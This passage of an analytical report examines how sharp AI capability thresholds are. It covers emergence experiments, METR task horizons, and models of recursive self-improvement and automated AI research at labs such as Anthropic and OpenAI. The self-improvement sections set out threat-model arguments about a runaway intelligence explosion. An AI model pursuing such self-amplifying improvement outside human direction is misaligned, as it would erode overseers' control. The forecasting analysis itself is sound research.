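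### Differences between runs

Published scaling curves usually rest on one trained model per size, so a sharp rise could reflect either a narrow threshold in the average curve or a sudden change in one run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers. Runs of the same size differed only in the *random seed*, which determines chance elements such as the starting weights. The training problems had up to 35 digits, and the test problems had 40.

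At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that failed on the longer problems and one that mostly solved them. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average accuracy rose more gradually. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy also rose more gradually, except between two layers and three, where successful runs suddenly appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task, though most runs did not succeed until the networks were larger still.

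A single seed can therefore give a misleading curve. Suppose an experimenter trains one model at each of five successive sizes, and the chances of success are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Using the same seed for every size doesn't link the runs, because the starting weights of different-sized networks have no meaningful relation to each other. About 57% of curves produced this way would show one clean jump from failure to success. The jump would look as narrow as the gap between two neighbouring sizes, although the window covers the whole range.

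Hundreds of full training runs would be too expensive for large language models, so Zhao and colleagues took the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, randomised its last layer, and continued training 80 copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the right format. At 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% score expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all the copies scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version already did so consistently with 10% questions.

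This second experiment has the right design for finite-size scaling because the share of questions is the control parameter and model size is a separate variable. But it covers only two model sizes and few mixtures. Zhao and colleagues report that the larger model needs fewer questions, but they don't report whether its window is narrower. In the addition experiment, model size is the control parameter, and the natural choice for system size is the number of digits in the test problems, which stayed at 40. Repeating the experiment with 40, 80 and 160 digits would show whether longer problems have narrower windows.

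The two clusters also bear on a dispute over metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many sudden abilities result from scoring an answer as wrong unless every part is right, as in the k-step task, and that the jumps become smooth under a metric that gives partial credit. Lubana and colleagues reply that such metrics can ignore what matters in a task. One of them gives 11 and 22 the same score when the correct sum is 21. Berti and colleagues report that Du and colleagues still found jumps with continuous scores, and that Gu and colleagues found them in the loss on unseen data. Zhao and colleagues' clusters also remained visible in the loss, and a statistical test rejected a single peak. Both sides can be partly right, because the metric is the order parameter, and two order parameters of the same system can have different widths. One therefore cannot infer from a sharp change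 in one metric that the width shrinks with size, or from a smooth change in another that every threshold is an artefact.

### Claims of phase transitions

Two papers from 2025 claim phase transitions in language models more explicitly. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a network with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, using five seeds. Around epochs 230 to 250, several statistics of the generated text changed together. For example, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed. The control parameter is training time, as in many studies of grokking. The evidence consists of several steep curves for one network size and one task size, and Hong and Hong list finite-size scaling as future work.

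Sun and Haghighat varied model size, using six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They also changed the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. They calculated an energy, analogous to that of a magnet, from the similarity between the words in the generated text. At a temperature of about 1.2, the text turned into nonsense for every model size.

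Finite-size scaling requires a control parameter and a system size, which here are temperature and parameter count. The models share a threshold, which suggests that it shifts little or not at all with size. But Sun and Haghighat fitted each model's energy curve separately and did not test whether the change near a temperature of 1.2 becomes steeper in larger models, although their data might allow such a test.

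The paper's more striking claim is a second transition at about 7 billion parameters. Above the threshold temperature, the energy fell again in the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but stayed high in those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Parameter count is the control parameter here, which leaves no separate system size to vary. The paper also tested no model between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the data are consistent with either a jump or a change spread over that gap. Versions of Qwen2.5 for mathematics and programming had the same threshold, which makes it less likely to be an accident of one training run, but this result does not measure the transition's width.

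Using pre-training loss (the average error in predicting text during the main stage of training) as the control parameter gives a hint about the effect of model size. Du and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at many points in training. On four benchmarks, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then improved abruptly. Models of different sizes often performed about equally well at equal loss. If their curves of performance against loss really coincide, the window has the same width in loss for all three sizes, so enlarging a model moves it through the window without making the window narrower.

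Berti and colleagues also describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size. This is good evidence that size alone does not determine when a model gains an ability. It is weaker evidence about models trained in one consistent way, because each family can have its own threshold, and pooling many families with different thresholds produces a gradual curve.

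An accuracy curve is limited evidence about what happens inside a network. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a claim of emergence also needs evidence of a new internal organisation that permits a simpler description of the system. This requirement is separate from a narrowing window, because a network could reorganise gradually, or a score could jump without any reorganisation.

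### Success against task length

Task length is a well-defined axis along which to measure a threshold's width. Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They give AI agents tasks with known human completion times, then fit a logistic curve to the agents' success against the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 80%.

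The ratio of the two horizons gives the width. On a logistic curve, the distance between 10% and 90% is 2 ln 9/ln 4 = 3.17 times the distance between 50% and 80%, so

w = 3.17 log₁₀(50% horizon/80% horizon)

in decades of task length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, gives the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR has published the others in the table.

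| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio | Width in decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 h 06 min | at least 16 h | at least 5.2 | at least 2.3 |

There is no sign of narrowing in these numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 has a wider window than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gives only a lower bound on the 50% horizon, because its tasks cannot measure longer horizons reliably. Mythos Preview's window could therefore be narrower or wider than Opus 4.5's, and the same limit applies to any stronger model. The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from METR's original set of tasks, which METR has since revised, so part of the difference between the models may come from the tasks.

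The trend across earlier models points the same way. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and that the two doubled every 204 and 207 days respectively. If these rates were exact, the ratio would shrink by only about 2% a year, and the difference between them is within the margin of error. Longer horizons thus moved the window to longer tasks without visibly changing its width on the logarithmic axis. (How many months a given task spends inside the window also depends on how fast horizons grow.)

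### Why these curves are so wide

Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is the k-step task with minutes as steps, so success falls from 90% to 10% over 1.34 decades of task length, and the 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio is fairly close to this, but Claude Opus 4.5's is more than three times the predicted value. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

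Ruiqi Zhao shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that such a curve cannot establish this. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI agent, and averaging over them flattens the curve. A mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same logistic curve whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. So can tasks whose failure rate rises with time. The curve's width therefore includes both the spread of thresholds between tasks and the gradual decline of success on each task, just as the width floor of any varied system combines the two.

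Repeated runs help to separate the width caused by chance mistakes from the width caused by differences between tasks. If chance mistakes caused most failures, an agent would often succeed in one attempt at a task and fail in another. Nguyen and Fithian, whom Ruiqi Zhao cites, found that in 83% of cases all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Most of the width therefore seems to come from differences between tasks.

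A second comparison gives a rough estimate of the threshold's width for a single kind of task. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, four runs are as risky as one run of a task four times as long, so the horizon for succeeding in all four runs should be a quarter of the horizon for one. This holds however much failure rates differ between tasks. But Merlet Echavarría found that the four-run horizon was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Ruiqi Zhao's model, this implies that the chance of success on a given kind of task falls with its length t roughly as exp(−(t/s)^1.6), where s depends on the difficulty. That chance falls from 90% to 10% over about a sevenfold increase in length (0.84 decades), compared with a factor of about 1,800 for the overall curve of Claude Opus 4.5.

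The sevenfold figure depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that, for a given task, repeated runs are independent. Runs started together can share a technical fault, which makes their results more alike and the window look too narrow. Ruiqi Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches. For five leading models in METR's original data, this comparison still suggested a steeper decline than a constant failure rate would produce. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The second assumption is that a longer task is simply more of the same process. This cannot be tested with METR's data because no task appears at two lengths.

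The agreement between runs also limits how much a majority vote among them can help. If an agent nearly always solves one task and nearly always fails another, voting changes neither result, and the spread between tasks remains.

The window is far wider for ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged whether answers from 41 language models were usable without edits. The log-odds of success fell by only 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length, compared with about 1.35 for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks. Taken literally, a slope of 0.27 gives a 10–90 width of 16 decades, far more than the tasks' range of under a minute to over a week, so it is better to compare slopes than widths.

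Differences between occupations do not fully explain the flatness. When Mertens and colleagues analysed groups of occupations separately, about half the groups had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and the others had slopes between −0.14 and −0.39. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length probably flatten the curves too, because they mix tasks of different lengths at each point on the axis.

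In this study, the slope was −0.32 for models with more than 100 billion parameters and −0.23 for smaller ones, a statistically significant difference that makes the larger models' window about 28% narrower. However, two broad size groups are not enough to determine a width exponent, and the larger models improved mainly on short tasks and only modestly on long ones. Newer models did better than older ones on both short and long tasks, but their slopes were almost the same (−0.28 for newer models and −0.27 for older ones).

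## How sharp could a threshold be in a research community or an AI industry?

AI systems now write code, run experiments and analyse results at the companies that build them, so a better model can help its developers make the next one. Some researchers expect this feedback to pass a critical strength, beyond which progress sustains itself. A research community is finite, like a magnet or a network, so its threshold would have a width. That width would depend on how many independent parts the community has and how their contributions combine.

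### A chain reaction of improvements

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. In a reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that one split causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, and grows until something stops it if k is above 1. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first reactor layer by layer and ran it in December 1942 at k = 1.0006. The number of neutrons then doubled about every two minutes.

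Yudkowsky argued that research could behave in the same way. If each improvement to an AI system leads to k further improvements of equal size, a single one eventually produces a total of

1 + k + k² + ... = 1/(1 − k).

This is 10 when k = 0.9, 100 when k = 0.99, and about 1,700 when k = 0.9994. At k = 1 it has no limit. The last small increase in k can therefore matter far more than all the earlier ones, even if it looks ordinary to the people who make it.

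Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put a similar argument in economic terms in 2025. Their parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets it do twice as much research in the same time on the same chips. Each doubling of cumulative effort then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2 this factor is 0.87, so progress accelerates, and with r = 0.8 it is 1.15, so progress slows down. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) reports that Eth and Davidson consider such an acceleration plausible once AI has automated AI research.

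The evidence does not show whether r is above or below the boundary of 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which puts r at about 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object that all such estimates so far rest on flawed data and models.

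Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that change would be gradual. Somebody will probably build AI systems that are poor, then mediocre, at improving AI before anyone builds an excellent one. Each of these weaker systems will speed up research a little, and people will invest heavily to get the most out of it. On this view, k rises in small steps, and the world is already changing quickly by the time k reaches 1. A sudden jump would require some ingredient that is nearly useless until it is complete.

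People who expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities cite human evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet only humans build rockets. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for skill at technology, so it could miss a large gain until a small change happened to produce it, whereas AI developers look for such gains all the time.

Christiano's and Yudkowsky's arguments can both be right, because Christiano's is mainly about how the control parameter k changes and Yudkowsky's is about the response to it. If k rises steadily, the response 1/(1 − k) is only 2 at k = 0.5 and 5 at k = 0.8, so most of the effect comes late. They disagree about whether k itself can jump, which the formula doesn't determine.

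However, the number of generations weakens the comparison with a reactor. After n generations, the effect of an improvement has been multiplied by k^n. It has shrunk to a tenth if k = 10^(−1/n) and grown tenfold if k = 10^(1/n). These two values of k differ by about 4.6/n.

| Generations | Effect shrinks to a tenth at k = | Effect grows tenfold at k = | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.794 | 1.259 | 0.465 |
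| 100 | 0.977 | 1.023 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.9977 | 1.0023 | 0.0046 |

At k = 1.0006, neutrons need about 1,150 generations to double in number, which took two minutes in Fermi's reactor. AI models have gone through far fewer generations. After ten generations, k = 0.9994 and k = 1.0006 give results that differ by about 1%. The threshold in AI research is therefore much less sharp than a reactor's, unless improvements start to follow one another much faster.

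Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, comes to a compatible conclusion by a different route. In this model, the counterpart of k is

R = χa/σ.

Here a is the boost that an improvement could give to later research, χ is the fraction of it that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ measures how much harder the next improvement becomes. Suppose something gives the research a small lead. Close to the threshold, the lead grows at a rate of about

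λ = vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ),

where v is the speed of progress and τ is the delay before an improvement benefits research. This rate passes smoothly through zero at R = 1. Research that has just become self-amplifying thus looks like ordinary acceleration, as Burtsev points out. Extra money or staff can raise v and make progress faster without changing R at all.

Burtsev also simulates four scenarios with increasingly strong feedback. The formula for R gives peak values of about 0.18, 1.06, 2.1 and 5.3. The time between two milestones of capability shrinks by a factor of 4.5 from the first scenario to the second, 4.4 from the second to the third, and 6 from the third to the fourth. Crossing the threshold at R = 1, between the first two scenarios, therefore coincides with about the same speedup as the next step. In the second scenario, R exceeds 1 only while capability is between about 11% and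 30% of an assumed limit, after which further progress becomes too difficult. Burtsev chose these parameters for illustration, not as a forecast.

### How many independent units does an industry have?

Counting companies or AI agents usually overstates the size of an industry for the purpose of finite-size scaling. Suppose the total output is a weighted sum of the outputs of separate laboratories, with shares s₁, s₂ and so on. If the laboratories fluctuate independently with the same variance v, the variance of the total is v times the sum of the squared shares. The average of N equal laboratories has variance v/N. Setting the two equal gives

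N_eff = 1/Σs².

Five laboratories with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% have squared shares that add up to 0.225, so N_eff is 1/0.225, or about 4.4 equal laboratories. If one laboratory held 60% and four others held 10% each, N_eff would be only 2.5. Small laboratories barely affect N_eff. Splitting the 10% laboratory in the first example into ten with 1% each raises the number of laboratories from 5 to 14, but N_eff only from 4.4 to 4.6.

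Correlation lowers N_eff further. If N equal units each have variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Comparing this with v/N for independent units gives

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

However large N becomes, N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Units | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

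The second row corresponds to a real case. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents are at work at any one time on the most-used internal platform of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Copies of one model share its weaknesses. In METR's tests of AI agents, repeated runs on the same task mostly succeeded or failed together, which suggests that ρ is substantial when agents attempt the same problem. Agents on unrelated tasks probably have a much lower ρ, but even a ρ of 0.01 would make 30,000 agents equivalent to about 100 independent ones.

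If the outcome depended on a majority of these agents, the width would be roughly 1.28/√N_eff. That is 0.007 for 30,000 independent agents but 0.40 if ρ = 0.1. With ρ fixed at 0.1, increasing the number of agents from 100 to 30,000 would reduce the width only from 0.42 to 0.40. Shared errors therefore set a minimum width, and using several different models would reduce the width more than running extra copies of one.

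This width measures the spread between runs, but an industry has only one run, and the change in that run may be quite abrupt. In an industry of 4.4 effective laboratories, a breakthrough at the largest laboratory changes 30% of the total at once.

Besides being exposed to the same chance events, laboratories influence one another. Burtsev arranges these influences in a table with one entry for each pair of laboratories. Each entry is the number of improvements of the same size that one improvement at the first laboratory causes at the second. Research as a whole becomes self-amplifying when the table's largest eigenvalue, the growth factor of its fastest-growing pattern, exceeds 1. Suppose each of five identical laboratories has an internal k of 0.6, and an improvement at one also causes 0.12 improvements at each of the other four. The eigenvalue is then 0.6 + 4 × 0.12 = 1.08, so the five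 laboratories together sustain a reaction that none of them could sustain alone.

Sharing results can therefore move an industry over the threshold sooner. It also makes the laboratories cross together, so there may be one change instead of five smaller ones. In Burtsev's scenario of closed competition, by contrast, the leading laboratory starts right at the threshold, and weak exchange with the others raises the combined value only slightly.

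### Tasks that add up and tasks that hold each other up

AI research consists of many tasks, from choosing a question to fixing faulty code, and AI will automate some before others. Suppose each task has its own threshold on a scale of AI capability, and these thresholds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The share of automated work, f, then rises from 10% to 90% over a capability range of 2.56σ. This width is the same as for any other sum of separate parts, and it doesn't depend on the number of tasks.

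The speed of research is another matter if every task must be done before a project can finish. Take a project that originally lasts one year, and let the automated share f take no time at all. The rest still takes 1 − f years, so the project goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1/(1 − f).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

| Capability, relative to the average threshold | Share of work automated | Speed-up |
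|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| +1.28σ | 90% | 10 |
| +2.33σ | 99% | 100 |
| +3.09σ | 99.9% | 1,000 |

The first 1.28σ above the average brings a fivefold gain, and the next 1.05σ brings a tenfold gain. By then the share of automated work, f, is nearly flat, so anyone tracking only f would think the process was levelling off just as research was speeding up most.

In practice, automated tasks take some time too. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast as people, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f + f/s) and cannot exceed s. With s = 10, automating 90% of the work gives a speed-up of 5.3, compared with 10 if automated tasks took no time, and automating 99% gives 9.2, compared with 100. With s = 100, the speed-up goes from 10% to 90% of its total rise as f goes from about 92% to 99.9%, a width of 0.08. With s = 1,000, the width is 0.009. The width shrinks as automated tasks get faster and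 does not depend on the number of tasks.

The number of tasks does affect when the last one is automated. The capability needed to automate all n tasks is the highest of their n thresholds. If the thresholds are independent and normally distributed, the 10–90 range of the highest is 2.56σ for a single task, 1.07σ for 100 tasks and 0.75σ for 10,000. The range narrows more slowly than any inverse power of n. Going from 100 tasks to 10,000 narrows it by only 0.32σ but raises the typical capability required by about 1.35σ, so dividing research more finely in the model makes full automation look later as well as slightly more sudden.

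Human code review has already become a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Computing power may be another, since AI researchers need it for experiments, and faster thinking can speed up research only so much if experiments can't go faster too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs.

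Amdahl's law is probably too pessimistic here, because it assumes that nobody changes how they work. A laboratory with cheap programming and expensive experiments can write more careful code and run fewer trials. How far one input can replace another is therefore central to the debate, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the best attempt to measure this for labour and experimental computing was inconclusive. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in its model if automation advances fast enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, because a bottleneck consists of tasks that resist automation.

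In 2023, Davidson estimated the gap between partial and full automation in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI able to do 20% of them, with a range of several factors of ten around this. If the share of tasks AI can do follows a cumulative normal curve on a logarithmic axis of effective compute, and 99% counts as all of them, the 10–90 width is 3.2 decades, or a factor of about 1,700. A logistic curve gives 2.9 decades.

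That window is wide, and the estimate is more a judgement than a measurement. Davidson's later work with Houlden does not revise it, because that work focuses on what happens after AI has automated AI research. The estimate also covers cognitive tasks across the economy, including ones as different as nursing and accounting. AI research might have a narrower window, since its tasks are more alike and AI developers have a strong incentive to automate it first.

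### Tipping points in groups of people and AI agents

Experiments on groups test thresholds in a community more directly, although they deal with conventions and opinions, not research. In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues put people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Members met in pairs and earned money by choosing the same name for a picture, until each group had settled on one name. Confederates, who made up between about 15% and 35% of each group, then began to insist on another name. They changed the convention in the groups where they made up about a quarter or more of the members, and failed in the rest.

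Ten groups are too few to show how wide this threshold is, although it looks sharp. One person is 3 to 5% of such a group, so the experimenters could not have varied the share more finely. Suppose the chance of success follows a logistic curve with a width of ten percentage points, and the ten minorities are evenly spaced from 15% to 35%. There would then be about a one in five chance that the five smaller minorities all fail and the five larger ones all succeed. The window may be narrow, but a fairly wide one could easily have produced the same result. To see whether it narrows as groups get larger, experimenters would need to repeat the experiment with groups of 25, 100 and 400.

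Theoretical models give a further reason to vary the size. Raúl Toral and Claudio Tessone reviewed finite-size effects in models of opinion in 2007, and argued that it is inappropriate to treat a society as infinitely large. One example is Serge Galam's model, in which people repeatedly meet in small groups and adopt the majority view, with ties going to one particular side. In the original version, the initial support this side needs to win doesn't depend on the size of the population. But if people meet only their neighbours, the required share falls towards zero as the population grows, because a larger population is more likely to contain a local cluster of supporters big enough to spread. An infinite population would therefore have no threshold. In a community of a few thousand researchers, this shift in the threshold's position could matter more than the threshold's width.

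In 2009, Luís Bettencourt and colleagues traced who wrote papers with whom in eight scientific fields, starting from each field's beginnings. As a successful field developed, its small separate groups of co-authors joined into one network that contained most of the field, much like the giant component of a random network. Cold fusion, which never produced a reliable result, did not go through this change. The comparison suggests a real transition in how a field organises itself. But each field developed only once, with its own history. In a random network, the largest component contains most of the nodes only well above the threshold, so the theory would predict a gradual rise.

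Groups of AI agents are easier to repeat and enlarge. Giordano De Marzo and colleagues gave language-model agents a choice between two options and showed each agent what the others had chosen. The agents tended to follow the majority, with a strength β that fell as the group grew. In the corresponding model, the average opinion m satisfies

m = tanh(βm),

which has a solution other than zero only if β exceeds 1. Small groups therefore reached a consensus and groups above a critical size did not. More capable models had larger critical sizes, and the best could agree in groups well beyond the size of informal human ones.

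This system is mathematically equivalent to the fully connected magnet, so its window in β should narrow as N^(−1/2). It should be about 4.5 times narrower with 1,000 agents than with 50. But β itself depends on N, so enlarging the group changes both the control parameter and the width. To measure the exponent, an experimenter would have to hold β fixed as N changes, perhaps by altering the instructions.

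Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) repeated the naming game with language models, in populations of 24 to 200 agents. Each agent remembered only its own recent meetings, but the populations still settled on shared names, and a committed minority could overturn them. The size of the minority needed varied greatly with the model and the name already in use. One model's threshold is a poor predictor of another's. A mixed population of models would have a range of thresholds even if each model alone had a sharp one.

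### How much of AI research do AI systems do?

Anthropic now publishes a measure of automation in its own research, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI collaborates under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of work was at AL3 or above in August, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

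The measured extent of automation depends heavily on the choice of order parameter. By these figures, automation is nearly complete if judged by AL3, well under way if judged by AL4, and not yet begun if judged by AL5. Under Amdahl's law, counting everything at AL3 or above as automated would imply a tenfold speed-up, while counting only AL4 would imply a 1.35-fold speed-up. The second figure is closer to Anthropic's own assessment, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

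Two points limit a curve but do not determine it. If the AL4 share follows a logistic curve that ends at 100%, a rise from 1% to 26% covers 0.81 of the curve's 10–90 width. The February figure was below 1%, so the true fraction is larger, and the 10–90 width would be at most 1.24 times the change that took place between February and August. That change includes new models, new tools and new habits among the staff, and no single scale of capability captures all of these.

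The ratings are uncertain. Anthropic based them on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. METR (2026) was more critical of the company's earlier evidence. It reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation, the case gradualists consider most likely.

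OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports different measures. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work in the research organisation, counting eight hours as a day. Before June the ratio was below 1. But running time is a poor measure of contribution. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck.

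Usage also varies widely between people. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing per day for agents, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. This variation tends to make the total rise gradually.

AI seems to be improving at the tasks that currently hold research back. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of human and Claude decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude models from 2025 beat the human choice 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. If judgement is the last bottleneck, this rate may matter more than the amount of code written.

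### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the equivalent of k from such data. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research, which is r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They put it at 1.
2. The proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point. This is the least certain of the three.
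3. The number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (2.72). They put it at 6.5.

The product exceeds 1 if the second quantity is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

To estimate the actual value, they start with a survey in which Anthropic staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Coding agents had no clear benefit in early 2025, and the ECI score of Claude models has since risen by 16 points. The gain per point is therefore (ln 4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9%. This makes the product 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical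 workers, would halve the product to 0.28.

The estimate is less robust than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the result depends considerably on which one is used. The table keeps their other numbers fixed, including the fourfold gain.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Gain per ECI point needed | Estimated product |
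|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

The highest estimate would put AI research over the threshold already, but that isn't a reason to believe it is there, because research effort has probably grown faster than threefold a year lately, which would lower the product again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The range from 0.21 to 1.18 is about twice as wide as the ten-generation window for k, so we know too little about where the industry stands for the exact sharpness of the threshold to be of much practical use. Two of the researchers behind the paper, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

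Nor is the product a constant. It has probably risen as AI became useful for research, and it can fall again. Suppose training requires two processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, whose computing costs add, so that the overall efficiency A satisfies

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If the two start out equal and AI can improve only the second, even unlimited improvement in the second only doubles A. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt: progress accelerates for a while, then stalls because of the part AI cannot improve. A community could pass the threshold several times this way, as AI becomes useful for one kind of research after another and exhausts each in turn.

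They also distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back on themselves. Algorithms could therefore cross a fairly sharp threshold while the economic effects, which add up over many different tasks, rise slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could get better measurements by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would help to show whether progress on separate AI research tasks mostly adds up or whether the tasks mostly delay one another. This affects the width of the threshold more than the number of researchers or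 agents does.

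## How quickly would a window be crossed in time?

A width measured in compute, capability or task length becomes a length of time only when we know how fast the control parameter moves. If it moves at a steady speed v,

crossing time = w/v.

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.70 decades (factors of ten) a year, according to *Trends in AI*, which the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026. At this rate, training compute would cross a window one decade wide in about 17 months and a window of 0.1 decades in about seven weeks. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives a crossing time of 15 to 20 months for one decade.

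This growth may slow. Part of it comes from longer training runs, whose duration has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects run length to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly still, at 2.5-fold a year, and training runs cannot take a rising share of the world's chips indefinitely.

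| Growth of training compute per year | Decades per year | Time to cross one decade | Time to cross 0.1 decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 0.70 | 17 months | 7 weeks |
| 3.6-fold | 0.55 | 22 months | 9 weeks |
| 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 30 months | 13 weeks |

The width and the speed must refer to the same control parameter. The window for three-digit addition was about 1.5 decades wide in the number of parameters. If developers increase training data in proportion to parameters, compute grows as the square of the number of parameters, so the same window is 3 decades wide in compute and takes more than four years to cross if compute grows fivefold a year. Better algorithms shorten the time if the control parameter is effective compute. Davidson's guess for the automation of cognitive tasks corresponds to a window of 3.2 decades, which takes 4.6 years to cross at the same rate of compute growth,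 but 2.7 years if algorithmic efficiency also triples every year.

If each run switches abruptly and the width comes from runs switching at different points, 17 months is instead the 80% range for the date of the switch.

### Task horizons

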